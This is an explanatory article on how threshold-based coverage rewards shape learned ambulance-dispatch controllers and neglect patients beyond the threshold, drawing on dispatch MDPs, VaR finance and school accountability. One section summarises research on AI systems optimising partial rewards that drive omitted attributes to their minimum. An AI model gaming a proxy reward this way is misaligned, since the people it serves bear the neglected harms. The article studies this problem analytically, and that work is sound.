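# Threshold-based coverage rewards in learned controllers and their effect on tail outcomes

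## What is a coverage objective, and how does a controller learn from it?

A coverage objective scores a system by the share of events that it handles within a fixed limit. In the best-known example, a city may ask its ambulance service to reach 90% of urgent calls within eight minutes, and judge the service by the percentage it achieves. The same score can serve as the numerical reward from which a controller learns. The controller here is a program that decides which ambulance to send to a call or where an idle one should wait. If the reward counts only arrivals within eight minutes, training does not directly account for how long the other patients wait.

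Suppose a call comes in at noon and an ambulance reaches the patient's door at 12:07. Jagtenberg (2016), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, defines the response time as the time from receipt of the call to arrival on scene, so it includes the dispatcher's questions and the crew's walk to the vehicle as well as the drive. The response time is the outcome, T, which here is 7 minutes. The threshold, τ, is the value that T must not exceed, here 8 minutes, so the call is a success. An arrival at 12:02 would have received the same credit, while arrivals at 12:09 and 12:40 would both have received none.

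Coverage is the fraction of outcomes T within the threshold τ, or P(T ≤ τ). Lateness is the amount by which an outcome exceeds the threshold, or max(T − τ, 0). The arrival at 12:09 is one minute late, and the one at 12:40 is 32 minutes late. The tail is the worst part of the distribution, here the longest waits. Coverage depends on how many calls are late but not on their lateness.

### The threshold reward

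Researchers usually describe a learning controller's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward at each step. A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the total reward the controller collects over one run, and reinforcement learning is a way to find a policy with a high expected return.

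Jagtenberg's model of ambulance dispatch is small enough to describe in full. The state records the location of a call that has just come in, if there is one, and whether each ambulance is idle or busy. With |V| possible locations and |A| ambulances, there are (|V| + 1) × 2^|A| states. The action is the choice of which ambulance to send. The transition probabilities combine the chance of a new call at each location in the next minute with the chance, about 1 in 38, that a busy ambulance becomes free. The reward is 0 for sending an ambulance that can arrive in time and −1 for sending one that cannot. When no ambulance is free, the reward is −5, which departs from pure coverage by penalizing an unanswered call more than a late one.

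Without that extra penalty, the scheme is equivalent to a threshold reward, written 1{T ≤ τ}: one for a call within the threshold and zero otherwise. (Jagtenberg's version subtracts one from every call, which leaves the ranking of policies alone.) The average of the threshold reward is

E[1{T ≤ τ}] = 1 × P(T ≤ τ) + 0 × P(T > τ) = P(T ≤ τ).

Over a run of N calls, the return is the number of calls reached in time. Dividing it by N gives the average reward per call, which is the coverage. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises expected return, so it will maximise coverage with no change to its algorithm.

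That step depends on two conditions. The first is that the controller cannot influence how many events there are; otherwise, maximising the number of successes may not maximise their fraction. Jagtenberg makes this point for ambulances, where dispatch decisions do not cause or prevent emergencies. The condition may not hold for a computer service that can turn requests away. The second condition is that later successes are not discounted. The textbook return, as set out in *R2L* (Farhi, 2025), multiplies a reward k steps later by γ^k, with γ below one, so later successes count for less, whereas coverage gives every call the same weight. *Tuning Approximate Dynamic Programming Policies for Ambulance Redeployment via Direct Search* (Maxwell, Henderson and Topaloglu, 2013) therefore uses no discounting and counts late calls over a horizon of one to two weeks.

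The controller learns a value for each action in each state, which is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Under an undiscounted threshold reward, this is the expected number of calls, from this one to the end of the run, that ambulances will reach in time. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates these values from experience. After each step it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next state. The estimated value of a dispatch that leaves a district empty therefore falls when an ambulance reaches the next call from that district late, even if the dispatch itself earned its reward. Jagtenberg knows the transition probabilities and so computes the values directly, by repeating the same kind of update over all states.

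For a larger fleet, the table of states is too large for any computer, so the controller has to approximate. Maxwell and colleagues built one that decides where a newly free ambulance should wait, with a penalty of 1 for each call that the assigned ambulance cannot reach within eight minutes. It rates a state by a weighted sum of congestion formulas, one for each ambulance base. A search procedure simulated two-week periods of ambulance work to find the weights that produced the fewest late calls. In a stylised simulation of Edmonton, Canada, with 16 ambulances, the share of late calls fell from 28.4% under a good fixed assignment of ambulances to bases to 24.8%. Weights fitted by regression, with the same penalty, gave 28.6%, so attaining high coverage depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

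### A threshold on each event and a threshold on the total

A different problem has a very similar description. Farhi maximises P(G ≥ ρ), the probability that the return G of a whole run reaches a target ρ. The threshold applies once, to the sum of the rewards, and the individual rewards can be any size. The running example is a driver who wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget.

The difference affects what the controller has to remember. Suppose the driver can finish the trip on side streets that always take 18 minutes, or on a motorway that takes 12 minutes on most days and 40 on bad ones. With 20 minutes left, the side streets are certain to succeed, but with 15 left, only the motorway has a chance. The right action differs even though the driver's position is the same, so the state must also contain the remaining target, which is the return still needed to reach the total.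 Farhi adds it to the state and shows that standard algorithms then apply; *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) does the same for rewards accumulated over a fixed number of steps. An ambulance controller with a threshold reward on each call does not need this extra information, because meeting the threshold on the next call earns a reward of one however many calls it has already missed.

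In *Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine*, Feng, Shi and colleagues look for treatment policies that maximise the probability that the time between medical events exceeds a limit in every period. For example, a policy might aim to keep a medical intern's mood high for at least four days in every week of follow-up. Under their assumptions, this probability is the expected product of the single-period probabilities, which they replace with a sum of logarithms that a standard learner can handle. Because of the logarithm, raising one period's probability from 10% to 20% increases the sum far more than raising another's from 80% to 90%, whereas a plain count of successes treats the two gains as equal.

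Computer services offer a simpler parallel to the ambulance: a scheduler can earn one point for every request that it answers before a deadline.

### Where coverage objectives came from

Coverage objectives were used to decide where to put public facilities before they were used in machine learning. In *The Maximal Covering Location Problem* (1974), Church and ReVelle observed that a public service has no obvious quantity to maximise, as a firm has profit. Planners therefore used surrogates, such as the total distance people had to travel to a facility or the largest distance anyone had to travel. An existing model found the smallest number of facilities that kept everybody within a chosen distance S, but that number could exceed the budget. Church and ReVelle instead asked how to place a fixed number of facilities, p, so that as many people as possible live within S of one.

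In their formulation, a_i is the population at place i, and y_i is 1 if at least one facility is within S of that place and 0 otherwise. The task is to maximise the sum of a_i × y_i while opening exactly p facilities. A place just beyond S and a place far beyond it both contribute zero. For planners concerned about this, the paper also offers a variant that maximises coverage within S while keeping everyone within a second, larger distance. The model became a standard one, and *Maximal Coverage Location Problem* (2016) counts more than 1,500 academic citations of it.

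A fire station stays where it is, but an ambulance that is out on one call cannot take the next. Daskin (1983), in *A Maximum Expected Covering Location Model*, extended the model, known as MEXCLP, to allow for this. Let q be the probability that an ambulance is busy, and let k ambulances be close enough to a place to reach it within the threshold. If they are busy independently of one another, all k are busy with probability q^k, and a place with demand d has an expected covered demand of

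d(1 − q^k).

With d = 10 calls a day and q = 0.3, one ambulance in range is expected to cover 7 calls, two to cover 9.1, and three to cover 9.73. The kth ambulance adds d(1 − q)q^(k−1), which shrinks as k grows, so the model spreads ambulances out once a busy district has a few. Jagtenberg applies this planning formula to control, in a dispatch rule that rates the ambulances still idle by the coverage they provide.

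The formula assumes that every ambulance is equally likely to be busy, regardless of where it is and whether the others are busy. *Maximal expected covering location problem. Revisited* relaxed these assumptions with a queueing model and found that its coverage estimates disagreed with those of MEXCLP. Correcting these assumptions does not remove a separate limitation. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, point out that the fractions in models of this kind represent uncertainty about whether an ambulance will be available or arrive in time, but not how much better a four-minute response is than a seven-minute one.

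### Why managers like them

Erkut and colleagues argue against coverage but describe its appeal fairly. Any council member can understand that a call is either covered or not, many services already report the percentage, and standard software can easily solve the resulting optimisation problems. They treat coverage as a proxy for the real aim, patient survival, and name reaching 90% of urgent calls within eight minutes as perhaps the most common standard. Jagtenberg reports a Dutch standard of 95% within 15 minutes for the most urgent calls.

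A percentage is also easy to write into a contract. One City of Santa Ana agreement in California sets a limit of 9 minutes 59 seconds for the most urgent category and requires the contractor to achieve 90% compliance each quarter and file quarterly reports. Compliance can be checked by counting late calls. Ventura County (2026), also in California, publishes a monthly table of calls and late calls by zone. In February 2026, 141 of 1,381 responses in the Thousand Oaks and Moorpark zone were late, so 89.79% were on time. Corrections to the recorded times removed nine late responses and approved exemptions removed another seven, which raised the final figure to 90.90%. The table has no column for how late the calls were.

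Ambulance providers can be fined for late responses. Multnomah County, Oregon, fined its ambulance contractor $513,650 for a single August in which 14% of 11,577 responses were late enough to incur penalties. De Dios reports in *Six months after a deal to ease fines, AMR still fails* that the fines had reached $8 million and the company was still missing the benchmark of 90% of responses within eight minutes. Enforcement varies, though. Champaign and Urbana, Illinois, apply the same standard, but CU-CitizenAccess' *No warnings or fines issued for Carle Arrow despite noncompliance* (2026) describes an unpenalized provider that would have missed the 90% mark even with a ten-minute limit.

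These contracts are one reason learned controllers have coverage rewards. Maxwell and colleagues chose their cost function partly because providers' contracts usually specify a percentage of calls within a threshold. But a contract with a 90% floor also sets a threshold on the total, so moving from 89% to 91% matters a great deal, while moving from 93% to 95% may not matter at all. A reward given for each call increases by the same amount in both cases.

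### Two policies compared over 100 calls

An invented example will fix the measures. Both policies answer 100 calls, and the threshold is eight minutes.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | 80 calls at 6 min, 20 at 10 min | 85 calls at 7.5 min, 15 at 30 min |
| Coverage | 80% | 85% |
| Mean response time | 6.8 min | 10.875 min |
| 90th percentile | 10 min | 30 min |
| Mean lateness per call | 0.4 min | 3.3 min |

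The 90th percentile is a quantile, the value at or below which 90% of outcomes fall. For 100 response times sorted from shortest to longest, it is the ninetieth. Mean lateness is averaged over all calls, with on-time calls counted as zero. Policy A has 20 calls that are 2 minutes late, so its mean lateness over 100 calls is 0.4 minutes (40 minutes in total), while policy B has 15 that are 22 minutes late, for a mean of 3.3 minutes (330 in total). The average response time of the slowest tenth of calls, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, is 10 minutes for A and 30 for B.

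Policy B has better coverage than policy A but is worse on every other measure. A controller that minimises the mean response time, like the one in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025), would choose A. A controller with a threshold reward would choose B, because it earns 85 points under B and 80 under A. It would still choose B if the 15 late patients waited three hours instead of 30 minutes. These numbers are made up, so they cannot show that real fleets face such a choice, but a reward that gives no credit for a call once it is late does push optimisation towards policies like B.

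## What does counting only outcomes within the threshold do to the others?

A saved minute adds to the coverage score only if it brings a call within the threshold. When capacity is scarce, a controller that maximises coverage therefore has reason to let comfortably early arrivals drift later towards the threshold, move effort to calls it can just bring inside, and neglect calls that are too far outside to bring in.

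### What a saved minute is worth

Suppose the dispatcher has a fixed number of units of effort, and each unit shortens one response by one minute. Effort might mean keeping a crew in reserve for one district or sending a closer ambulance to a call.

If response times were certain, the plan with the highest coverage would be easy to find. In an example with an eight-minute threshold, each unit of effort shortens one response by a minute. Moving 3 units away from a call with a 5-minute response leaves it covered, and those units can bring another call that was running 3 minutes late within the threshold. A call with a 20-minute response needs 12 units, which would be enough to cover four calls that were each 3 minutes late. The plan therefore starts with the calls that need the least effort, brings each of them to exactly eight minutes and puts no effort into the rest.

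Real response times vary, which softens this picture without changing its outline. Let m be the expected response time for a call, and let the actual time T be m plus random noise with cumulative distribution F and density f. The chance of success is

P(T ≤ τ) = F(τ − m),

and a small reduction in m raises it at the rate f(τ − m). That rate is the density of the response time at the threshold. A saved minute therefore adds most to coverage when the call is likely to land close to eight minutes, and little when the call is almost sure to be early or almost sure to be late. With normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the gains look like this:

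| Expected response time | Chance of success | Chance after saving one minute | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |
| 8 min | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 14 min | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |

Saving a minute for a patient with an expected wait of 8 minutes raises the score almost forty times as much as saving a minute for one with an expected wait of 14 minutes, though the second patient might benefit just as much.

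For calls whose expected response time is beyond the threshold, the second minute saved adds more to the reward than the first. A partial improvement adds very little, so the best plan tends either to bring such a call all the way within the threshold or to leave it alone. Within the threshold, each further minute saved adds less. Short response times therefore lengthen, but only until another minute of delay would put too many calls at risk of missing the threshold. The remaining safety margin shrinks as capacity becomes scarcer.

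A learning controller can arrive at the same pattern without knowing any densities. If no ambulance can reach a call in time, the immediate reward is zero whichever one goes, so the estimated values of the possible dispatches differ only because of their effect on later calls. The highest-valued choice may be to send the ambulance least likely to cover anyone else, even if it is the farthest away. A computer service can go further and abandon a request that has no chance of meeting its deadline.

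### Five districts and ten units of effort

The choice of objective can matter a lot when effort is limited. In an invented example, five districts are late by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 minutes, 18 minutes in all. The controller has ten units of effort, and each unit removes one minute from one district.

Maximising coverage brings the first four districts within the threshold, which uses all 10 units (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) and leaves the fifth 8 minutes late. Minimising the worst lateness means always working on the district that is currently latest. The fifth district gets 6.25 units, the fourth 2.25, the third 1.25 and the second 0.25. Those four each finish 1.75 minutes late, the first is still 1 minute late, and no district is within the threshold.

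There are compromises in between. For each possible number of covered districts, the table gives the allocation with the smallest worst lateness.

| Districts covered | Lateness left in districts 1 to 5 (min) | Worst lateness (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 |

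Total lateness is 8 minutes in every row, apart from rounding, so maximising coverage here concentrates lateness on fewer districts without adding to the total. The increase in the worst lateness also grows steeply with each district covered, from a quarter of a minute for the first to 4 minutes for the fourth.

The bottom row may still be the right choice, depending on how harm grows with delay. If harm sets in abruptly at the threshold, so that a patient reached 2 minutes late fares no better than one reached 8 minutes late, the bottom row is best because it saves four of the five districts. If each extra minute does the same harm, all five rows are equally good. If each minute does more harm than the one before, the top row is best. The example shows a trade-off in which a coverage reward favours the bottom row whatever the medical facts are.

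### When no harm follows

With 18 units instead of ten, the controller can bring all five districts within the threshold, so coverage no longer conflicts with the worst case. Having enough units for every district is the simplest case in which a threshold reward is harmless. With 12 units, the controller can still cover only four districts. Sending the two spare units to the fifth would cut its lateness from 8 minutes to 6, but the controller has no incentive to do so because its reward would not increase.

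Harm can also fail to appear when capacity is scarce, if one policy is better at every threshold. Policy A *first-order stochastically dominates* policy B if

P(T_A ≤ t) ≥ P(T_B ≤ t) for every t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. Here T_A and T_B are the response times under the two policies. When this holds, A has coverage at least as good as B's at eight minutes, at twenty and at every other limit. Each percentile of its response times is at least as short, and so is the average of its slowest tenth. Taking 30 seconds off the handling of every call would produce an improvement of this kind.

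If one available policy dominates all the others, a controller that selects it for its coverage does not worsen the tail. However, two policies can have the same coverage at eight minutes while one has a much shorter tail. A threshold reward scores them equally, so training could end with either.

Dominance fails when the two cumulative distributions cross, as they do for the two invented policies compared earlier over 100 calls. At a seven-minute threshold, policy A has 80% coverage and policy B has none. B leads at eight minutes, and A leads again at ten, by 100% to 85%. Recomputing coverage at several thresholds is easy and can reveal such crossings. If the ranking changes, the choice of threshold determines which policy scores higher. None of the five-district allocations dominates another either, because a dominating policy must have a shorter average time, and all five allocations have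 the same average.

Dominance also compares distributions, so one policy can dominate another and still make some people wait longer. Suppose a new policy changes the response times in two districts from 4 and 10 minutes to 9 and 4, respectively. The new pair dominates the old one, but the first district now waits more than twice as long.

### An investor with a limit on the probability of loss

Finance researchers have worked out the consequences of a threshold more precisely than ambulance planners have. Banks commonly manage risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed only with some small probability α. A limit on VaR requires wealth to stay above a floor with probability at least 1 − α, so it is a coverage target for wealth. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro asked how a rational investor would behave under such a limit.

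Their investor starts with wealth W₀, trades stocks and a riskless bond continuously, and cares about final wealth W on a fixed date. The utility function u(W) is increasing and concave, so the investor is risk-averse: an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. Markets are complete, which means that the investor can buy any pattern of payoffs across the possible states of the economy on that date. Let ξ be the price of a dollar in a given state per unit of that state's probability, with today's price equal to 1. Dollars are dear in bad states, when output and share prices are low. With w as the floor, the problem is to maximise

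E[u(W)]

subject to

E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ w) ≥ 1 − α.

The first constraint is the budget and the second is the VaR limit. Setting α to 1 removes the limit, and setting it to 0 requires the investor to stay above the floor in every state.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the solution. When the limit binds, it splits the states into regions according to their price:

| States | Price range | Final wealth |
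|---|---|---|
| Good | ξ < ξ_low | I(yξ) |
| Intermediate | ξ_low ≤ ξ < ξ_high | w |
| Bad | ξ ≥ ξ_high | I(yξ) |

The function I is the inverse of marginal utility, u′. The number y is set so that the plan uses exactly the available budget, and a larger y means less wealth wherever I(yξ) applies. In good states the investor's preferred wealth is above the floor, w. In intermediate states it would fall below w, so the investor buys enough insurance to finish exactly at w. In bad states the investor buys no insurance, and wealth drops abruptly from w to a much lower level. The upper boundary satisfies P(ξ > ξ_high) = α, so the investor uses all of the permitted probability of loss.

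The proof shows why the investor gives up on the costliest states. In each state, the investor chooses W to maximise

u(W) − yξW + b·1{W ≥ w},

where b is the value of relaxing the VaR limit slightly. (Basak and Shapiro write it as y₂.) The last term is a threshold reward. It has the same size in every state, but collecting it gets more expensive as ξ rises, because each dollar costs more and the gap up to the floor is also wider. At ξ_high the cost of reaching the floor equals b, and in any worse state it exceeds b. The fifth district went without help for the same reason: it would have counted for one success like any other district, and it cost 8 units.

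The boundary depends only on α and the distribution of state prices, so a cautious investor and a bold one with the same limit leave the same states uninsured.

Losses in the bad states are larger than they would have been with no limit. The budget is fixed, so the money to insure the intermediate states has to come from the good and bad states. In the formula, the limit raises y, which lowers I(yξ) in both.

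We can calculate the size of this effect for one case that Basak and Shapiro plot, in which the investor has logarithmic utility, starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, a one-year horizon and α of 1%. The boundaries are 0.99 and 2.23. With logarithmic utility, I(yξ) equals 1/(yξ), and the lower boundary implies that 1/y is about 0.89, compared with 1 for an investor with no limit. The constrained investor therefore holds about 11% less than the unconstrained one in every good or bad state. At the edge of the bad region, the unconstrained investor has 0.45 and the constrained investor has 0.40, whereas in a slightly better state the constrained investor would have had 0.90.

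Comparing wealth state by state does not fully show whether large losses are worse on average, because the range of states that count as bad can also change. Proposition 2 addresses this by further assuming constant relative risk aversion, a constant interest rate and a constant market price of risk (the extra return that investors earn for bearing risk). Under these assumptions, the expected size of large losses is at least as great with the VaR limit as without it.

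The limit raised losses in the bad states modestly, by 1% to 10%, in Basak and Shapiro's calculations. These covered several levels of risk aversion, values of α from 1% to 5%, and horizons from three months to a year. The difference is much larger when the comparison is with the limit on expected losses that they propose as a replacement.

Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, modeled an economy with both similar VaR-constrained investors and unregulated ones, and solved for the resulting share prices. In most cases the VaR limits reduced volatility and made severe market falls less likely, as regulators hoped. In some cases they made extreme falls more likely, because constrained investors switched to gambling in very bad states. This effect was typically strong when α was high or when investors consumed a large share of their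 wealth.

The two papers are compatible, because a limit that worsens the tail for the investor who must obey it can still improve the tail for the market as a whole. In the model of Berkelaar and colleagues, each constrained investor still insures the intermediate states and leaves the worst ones uninsured. But share prices depend on everyone's trades, and those trades usually reduce market volatility.

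### What carries over to a controller

Proposition 1 relies heavily on complete markets, which let the investor move money between states at known prices, in any amount and without loss. A dispatcher can't move resources this freely, because crews come in whole numbers and ten minutes saved in the city centre may not help a village 40 kilometres away. We therefore can't expect a clean boundary between served and neglected calls in a real city, or use the figure of 101–110% to estimate how much worse the neglected calls will fare.

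The argument about the fixed bonus needs far fewer assumptions. If every success earns the same reward, and some successes use more of a scarce resource than others, then a controller that maximises the number of successes will skip the cases that use the most. The resource can be crews or processors as well as dollars. The argument does assume that the controller can identify those cases in advance. A dispatcher who knows the address usually can, but a scheduler that does not know how long a computer request will take may not be able to, and the requests it neglects will then less reliably be the longest ones.

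The risk-averse investor still values every dollar below the floor, so wealth in the bad states falls but never reaches zero. A controller rewarded only for the number of successes has no such term in its objective, so nothing in the objective limits how bad a failure can be. Basak and Shapiro mention an example, due to Browne, of an investor who only wants to maximise the probability of reaching a given level of wealth by a deadline. That investor's best policy is to buy a binary option, which pays a fixed sum or nothing.

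The investor also differs from the controller in treating the threshold as a constraint. Once the probability of staying above the floor reaches 99%, the investor has no reason to raise it further and goes back to maximising utility. A controller rewarded for maximising coverage has a reason to keep raising coverage until it reaches 100%.

### Attributes that the reward leaves out

A coverage reward is one instance of a wider problem, in which a reward includes only some of the things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose reward depends on only J of them, with J less than L. More of any attribute is better for the person, but every attribute uses up a shared resource, so the machine can raise all of them together only until the resource runs out. Each attribute also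 has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

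In the ambulance case, coverage is the attribute in the reward and the promptness of late calls is the omitted one. Promptness here means how far the wait for those calls falls below some very long wait. The controller can keep trading promptness for coverage as long as slower service for late calls frees crews to reach other patients in time. The theorem doesn't apply where slower service frees no such crews. For example, if an ambulance is based in a remote valley, too far from anywhere else to cover other calls, answering the valley's own calls slowly doesn't free it to help patients elsewhere.

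Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this first result is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be bad. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it must be bad. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states that give the person at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Optimising any reward that omits an attribute then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. Loosely, it means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

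They also give conditions that guarantee compactness. The main one is a form of diminishing returns. An attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase divided by the resource that increase uses, must never rise as the attribute grows and must shrink towards zero. Utility and resource use must also each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute must always use at least some fixed amount of the resource.

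One example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward it for only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. The same happens for every other pair of rewarded attributes. An early improvement, including one in coverage, is therefore weak evidence that a partial reward is safe.

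How far an ambulance service meets these conditions depends on how late an ambulance can be. If an ambulance is always free, the response time cannot exceed the longest drive in the region, which limits the harm from neglect. If calls can queue, a patient whom the controller keeps passing over can wait far longer than that. The model also limits the rewarded attributes only through the shared resource, whereas coverage cannot exceed 100%. A service that can reach 100% has enough capacity to make a coverage reward harmless.

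Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes help. One is to forbid the machine from altering the attributes that the reward omits, so that every gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain for the person. They expect this to be hard in general, because nobody can list everything that a reward leaves out. A coverage reward is an easier case because it is known to omit how late the late calls are, which can be calculated from the arrival times already in dispatch records. An equivalent rule for ambulances would let the controller raise coverage only if the late calls got no later.

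The other change is for the person to revise the reward at regular intervals, so that it always refers to the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. This works if the machine does not waste resources or change the world too quickly between revisions. A city would be doing something similar if it reviewed its longest waits every quarter and changed the reward when they grew.

### Pupils on either side of a pass mark

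Schools provide field evidence that effort moves towards near misses. The US federal law No Child Left Behind (NCLB) held schools accountable for the share of pupils who reached a set standard of proficiency. The standard works as a threshold and the share as coverage. A little extra teaching can bring a pupil who is just below the standard up to it, but a pupil far below would need much more. If teachers try to raise the share, scores should rise in the middle of the range and not at the bottom.

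Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found this pattern in the Chicago Public Schools. They studied the arrival of NCLB in 2002 and a similar set of measures that the district introduced in 1996. Both reforms notably raised reading and mathematics scores among pupils in the middle of the achievement distribution, but not among the least academically advantaged pupils.

The pattern appeared after two separate reforms, six years apart, so it is less likely that an unrelated event in one year caused it. The strictness of the standard also differed between grades and years, which allows a sharper test, because there is no reason that a general improvement in teaching would produce gains that shift with the pass mark. Neal and Schanzenbach take their results to suggest that changing the standard redirects teachers' attention towards the pupils near it.

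However, test scores are only indirect evidence of how teachers spent their time, because weaker pupils might have gained less from the same extra attention. The weakest pupils also only missed out on an improvement, which is milder than the prediction that a controller will take effort away from hopeless cases.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. Across the United States, NCLB raised fourth graders' mathematics scores at the lower percentiles as well as at the top. This fits the threshold account if many places set the standard low enough that weak pupils fell just short of it, but one cannot predict the result from that account without knowing where each standard lay.

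## What happened when ambulance dispatch was run for arrivals on time?

In simulations of a Dutch region, a dispatch rule designed to get more ambulances to patients on time reduced late arrivals by 18% but raised the mean response time by 37%. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, compared the rule with the usual practice of sending the closest idle ambulance. Because of the increase in mean response time, they do not claim that services should adopt the rule.

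The mean wait can rise without the longest waits getting longer, for example, if patients who used to wait six minutes now wait ten. To find out who waits longer, we need to look at how the rule chooses an ambulance, which Jagtenberg describes in full in her thesis.

### One model, two rewards

The thesis starts from the dispatch model described earlier, whose state shows which ambulances are idle but not where they are. The model treats an idle ambulance as already at its home base, even if it is still driving back from a hospital. If any ambulance is idle when a call comes in, the controller must send one at once.

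Jagtenberg solves this model with two different rewards:

| Situation | Late-arrival reward | Mean-time reward |
|---|---|---|
| No new call | 0 | 0 |
| Ambulance can arrive within the threshold | 0 | minus the driving time |
| Ambulance can only arrive later | −1 | minus the driving time |
| No ambulance is free | −N | −M |

In the experiments, N is 5, and M is 30 minutes for the Dutch region. The size of these two penalties matters little, because the controller in the model cannot influence how often all the ambulances are busy. In a real service it can, since a longer drive keeps an ambulance busy for longer. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in behaviour comes from the reward.

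In an invented region with two towns and two ambulances, nine calls in ten come from Town 2, and the threshold is 12 minutes. Ambulance 1 is closer to both towns, but ambulance 2 can also reach Town 2 in time. With the mean-time reward, the controller sends ambulance 1 to whichever town calls first, much as the closest-idle rule would. With the late-arrival reward, it sends ambulance 2 to Town 2 and keeps ambulance 1 available for Town 1.

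Most patients then wait longer than necessary, though still within the threshold, and the smaller town keeps its cover. A threshold reward can therefore favour an outlying place, as long as an ambulance can still reach it in time.

### Calls that no ambulance can reach in time

The realistic tests use the region of Utrecht, which has about 1.2 million people in roughly 1,400 square kilometres. The model divides the region into 217 postal areas and assigns calls to each in proportion to its population. The Dutch standard allows 15 minutes, and Jagtenberg reserves three of them for handling the call, which leaves a threshold of 12 minutes for the drive.

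A version with eight ambulances and an average of one call every 15 minutes was small enough for the MDP. Each round of updates over all the states still took about 70 minutes, and Jagtenberg stopped after 21 rounds, before the values had converged. Late arrivals became less frequent as the number of rounds increased.

The resulting policy is a huge table, so Jagtenberg fitted decision trees to show when it departs from the closest-idle rule. Ambulances can reach one group of postal areas within 12 minutes only from base 6. When the ambulance there is idle, the controller sends the closest ambulance to these areas in more than 98% of states. When it is busy, the next closest is at base 3, but sending that one would leave the east of the region without an idle ambulance. The controller sends one from the west instead. Jagtenberg points out that this objective does not penalize the longer drive,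 because the call would be late either way.

This is the neglect of calls beyond the threshold predicted in the previous section, and it appeared without anyone programming it as a rule.

For larger fleets the thesis offers a heuristic, a simpler rule that a computer can apply in real time. It uses the planning formula from MEXCLP, introduced earlier, to calculate how much expected coverage the region would lose if a given ambulance left:

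the sum of d_i(1 − q)q^(k_i − 1) over every place i that this ambulance can reach within the threshold.

As before, d_i is the demand at place i and q is the chance that an ambulance is busy, but k_i now counts only the idle ambulances within range. The heuristic considers the idle ambulances that can reach the new call in time, or all idle ambulances if none can, and sends the one whose departure reduces coverage the least.

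Suppose that q is 0.3 and two ambulances are idle near a new call. Ambulance X is one of three covering a district with 10 calls a day, so sending it would reduce the expected number of covered calls by 10 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.63 a day. Ambulance Y is the only one covering a village with 2 calls a day, so sending it would reduce the number by 2 × 0.7, or 1.4 a day. The heuristic sends X if X is 11 minutes from the patient and Y is 3 minutes away, and also if X is 35 minutes away and Y is 14.

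The 11-minute drive is longer than necessary but still within the threshold, while the 35-minute drive adds 21 minutes to a wait that was already too long. Apart from calls that have to queue, a call is late under this rule only if no idle ambulance can arrive in time. For every such call, the rule selects an ambulance without regard to how late it will arrive.

### Which patients waited longer

Jagtenberg tested the policies in a more detailed simulation, in which calls can queue and a returning ambulance can take a new call. With eight ambulances, the closest-idle rule was late for about 36% of calls. Both the heuristic and the MDP with the late-arrival reward did better. The heuristic did best when it used the ambulances' actual positions rather than their destinations.

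The heuristic beat the closest-idle rule at the threshold but did worse at longer response times, so the two cumulative distributions cross and neither policy dominates. Jagtenberg expects that managers would in practice prefer the closest-idle rule because of its better performance at longer response times. The thesis plots the distributions without giving percentiles, so it is hard to tell how much worse the heuristic did there.

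The clearest comparison is between the two MDPs. The MDP with the late-arrival reward produced nearly the same distribution as the heuristic did when it used destinations, while the MDP with the mean-time reward produced one very similar to the closest-idle rule's. In this one model of one region, changing the reward was enough to move the controller from one pattern to the other.

The heuristic had fewer late arrivals than the closest-idle rule at every value of q Jagtenberg tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. It had the fewest at about 0.2, although ambulances were actually busy about 38% of the time.

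The headline figures come from a more realistic version with 19 ambulances and a call every 10 minutes. The share of calls with a late ambulance fell from 5.3% to 4.3%, but the mean response time rose from 390 to 535 seconds. For every 100 calls, one more ambulance arrived on time, while patients waited about four hours longer in total.

Late calls cannot account for most of that extra waiting. Under the closest-idle rule, late calls took at least 720 seconds each, so on-time calls must have averaged at most 371 seconds. If on-time calls had stayed that quick under the heuristic, late calls would have had to average about 70 minutes to bring the overall mean up to 535 seconds. Such a long average drive isn't credible in a region with the same area as a square 37 kilometres on each side. Queues can't explain it either, because on average only about four of the 19 ambulances would be busy.

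Even if the late calls had averaged 40 minutes, a generous estimate, the on-time calls would have slowed by at least 80 seconds on average. So at least half of the increase, and probably much more, came from patients an ambulance still reached within the threshold.

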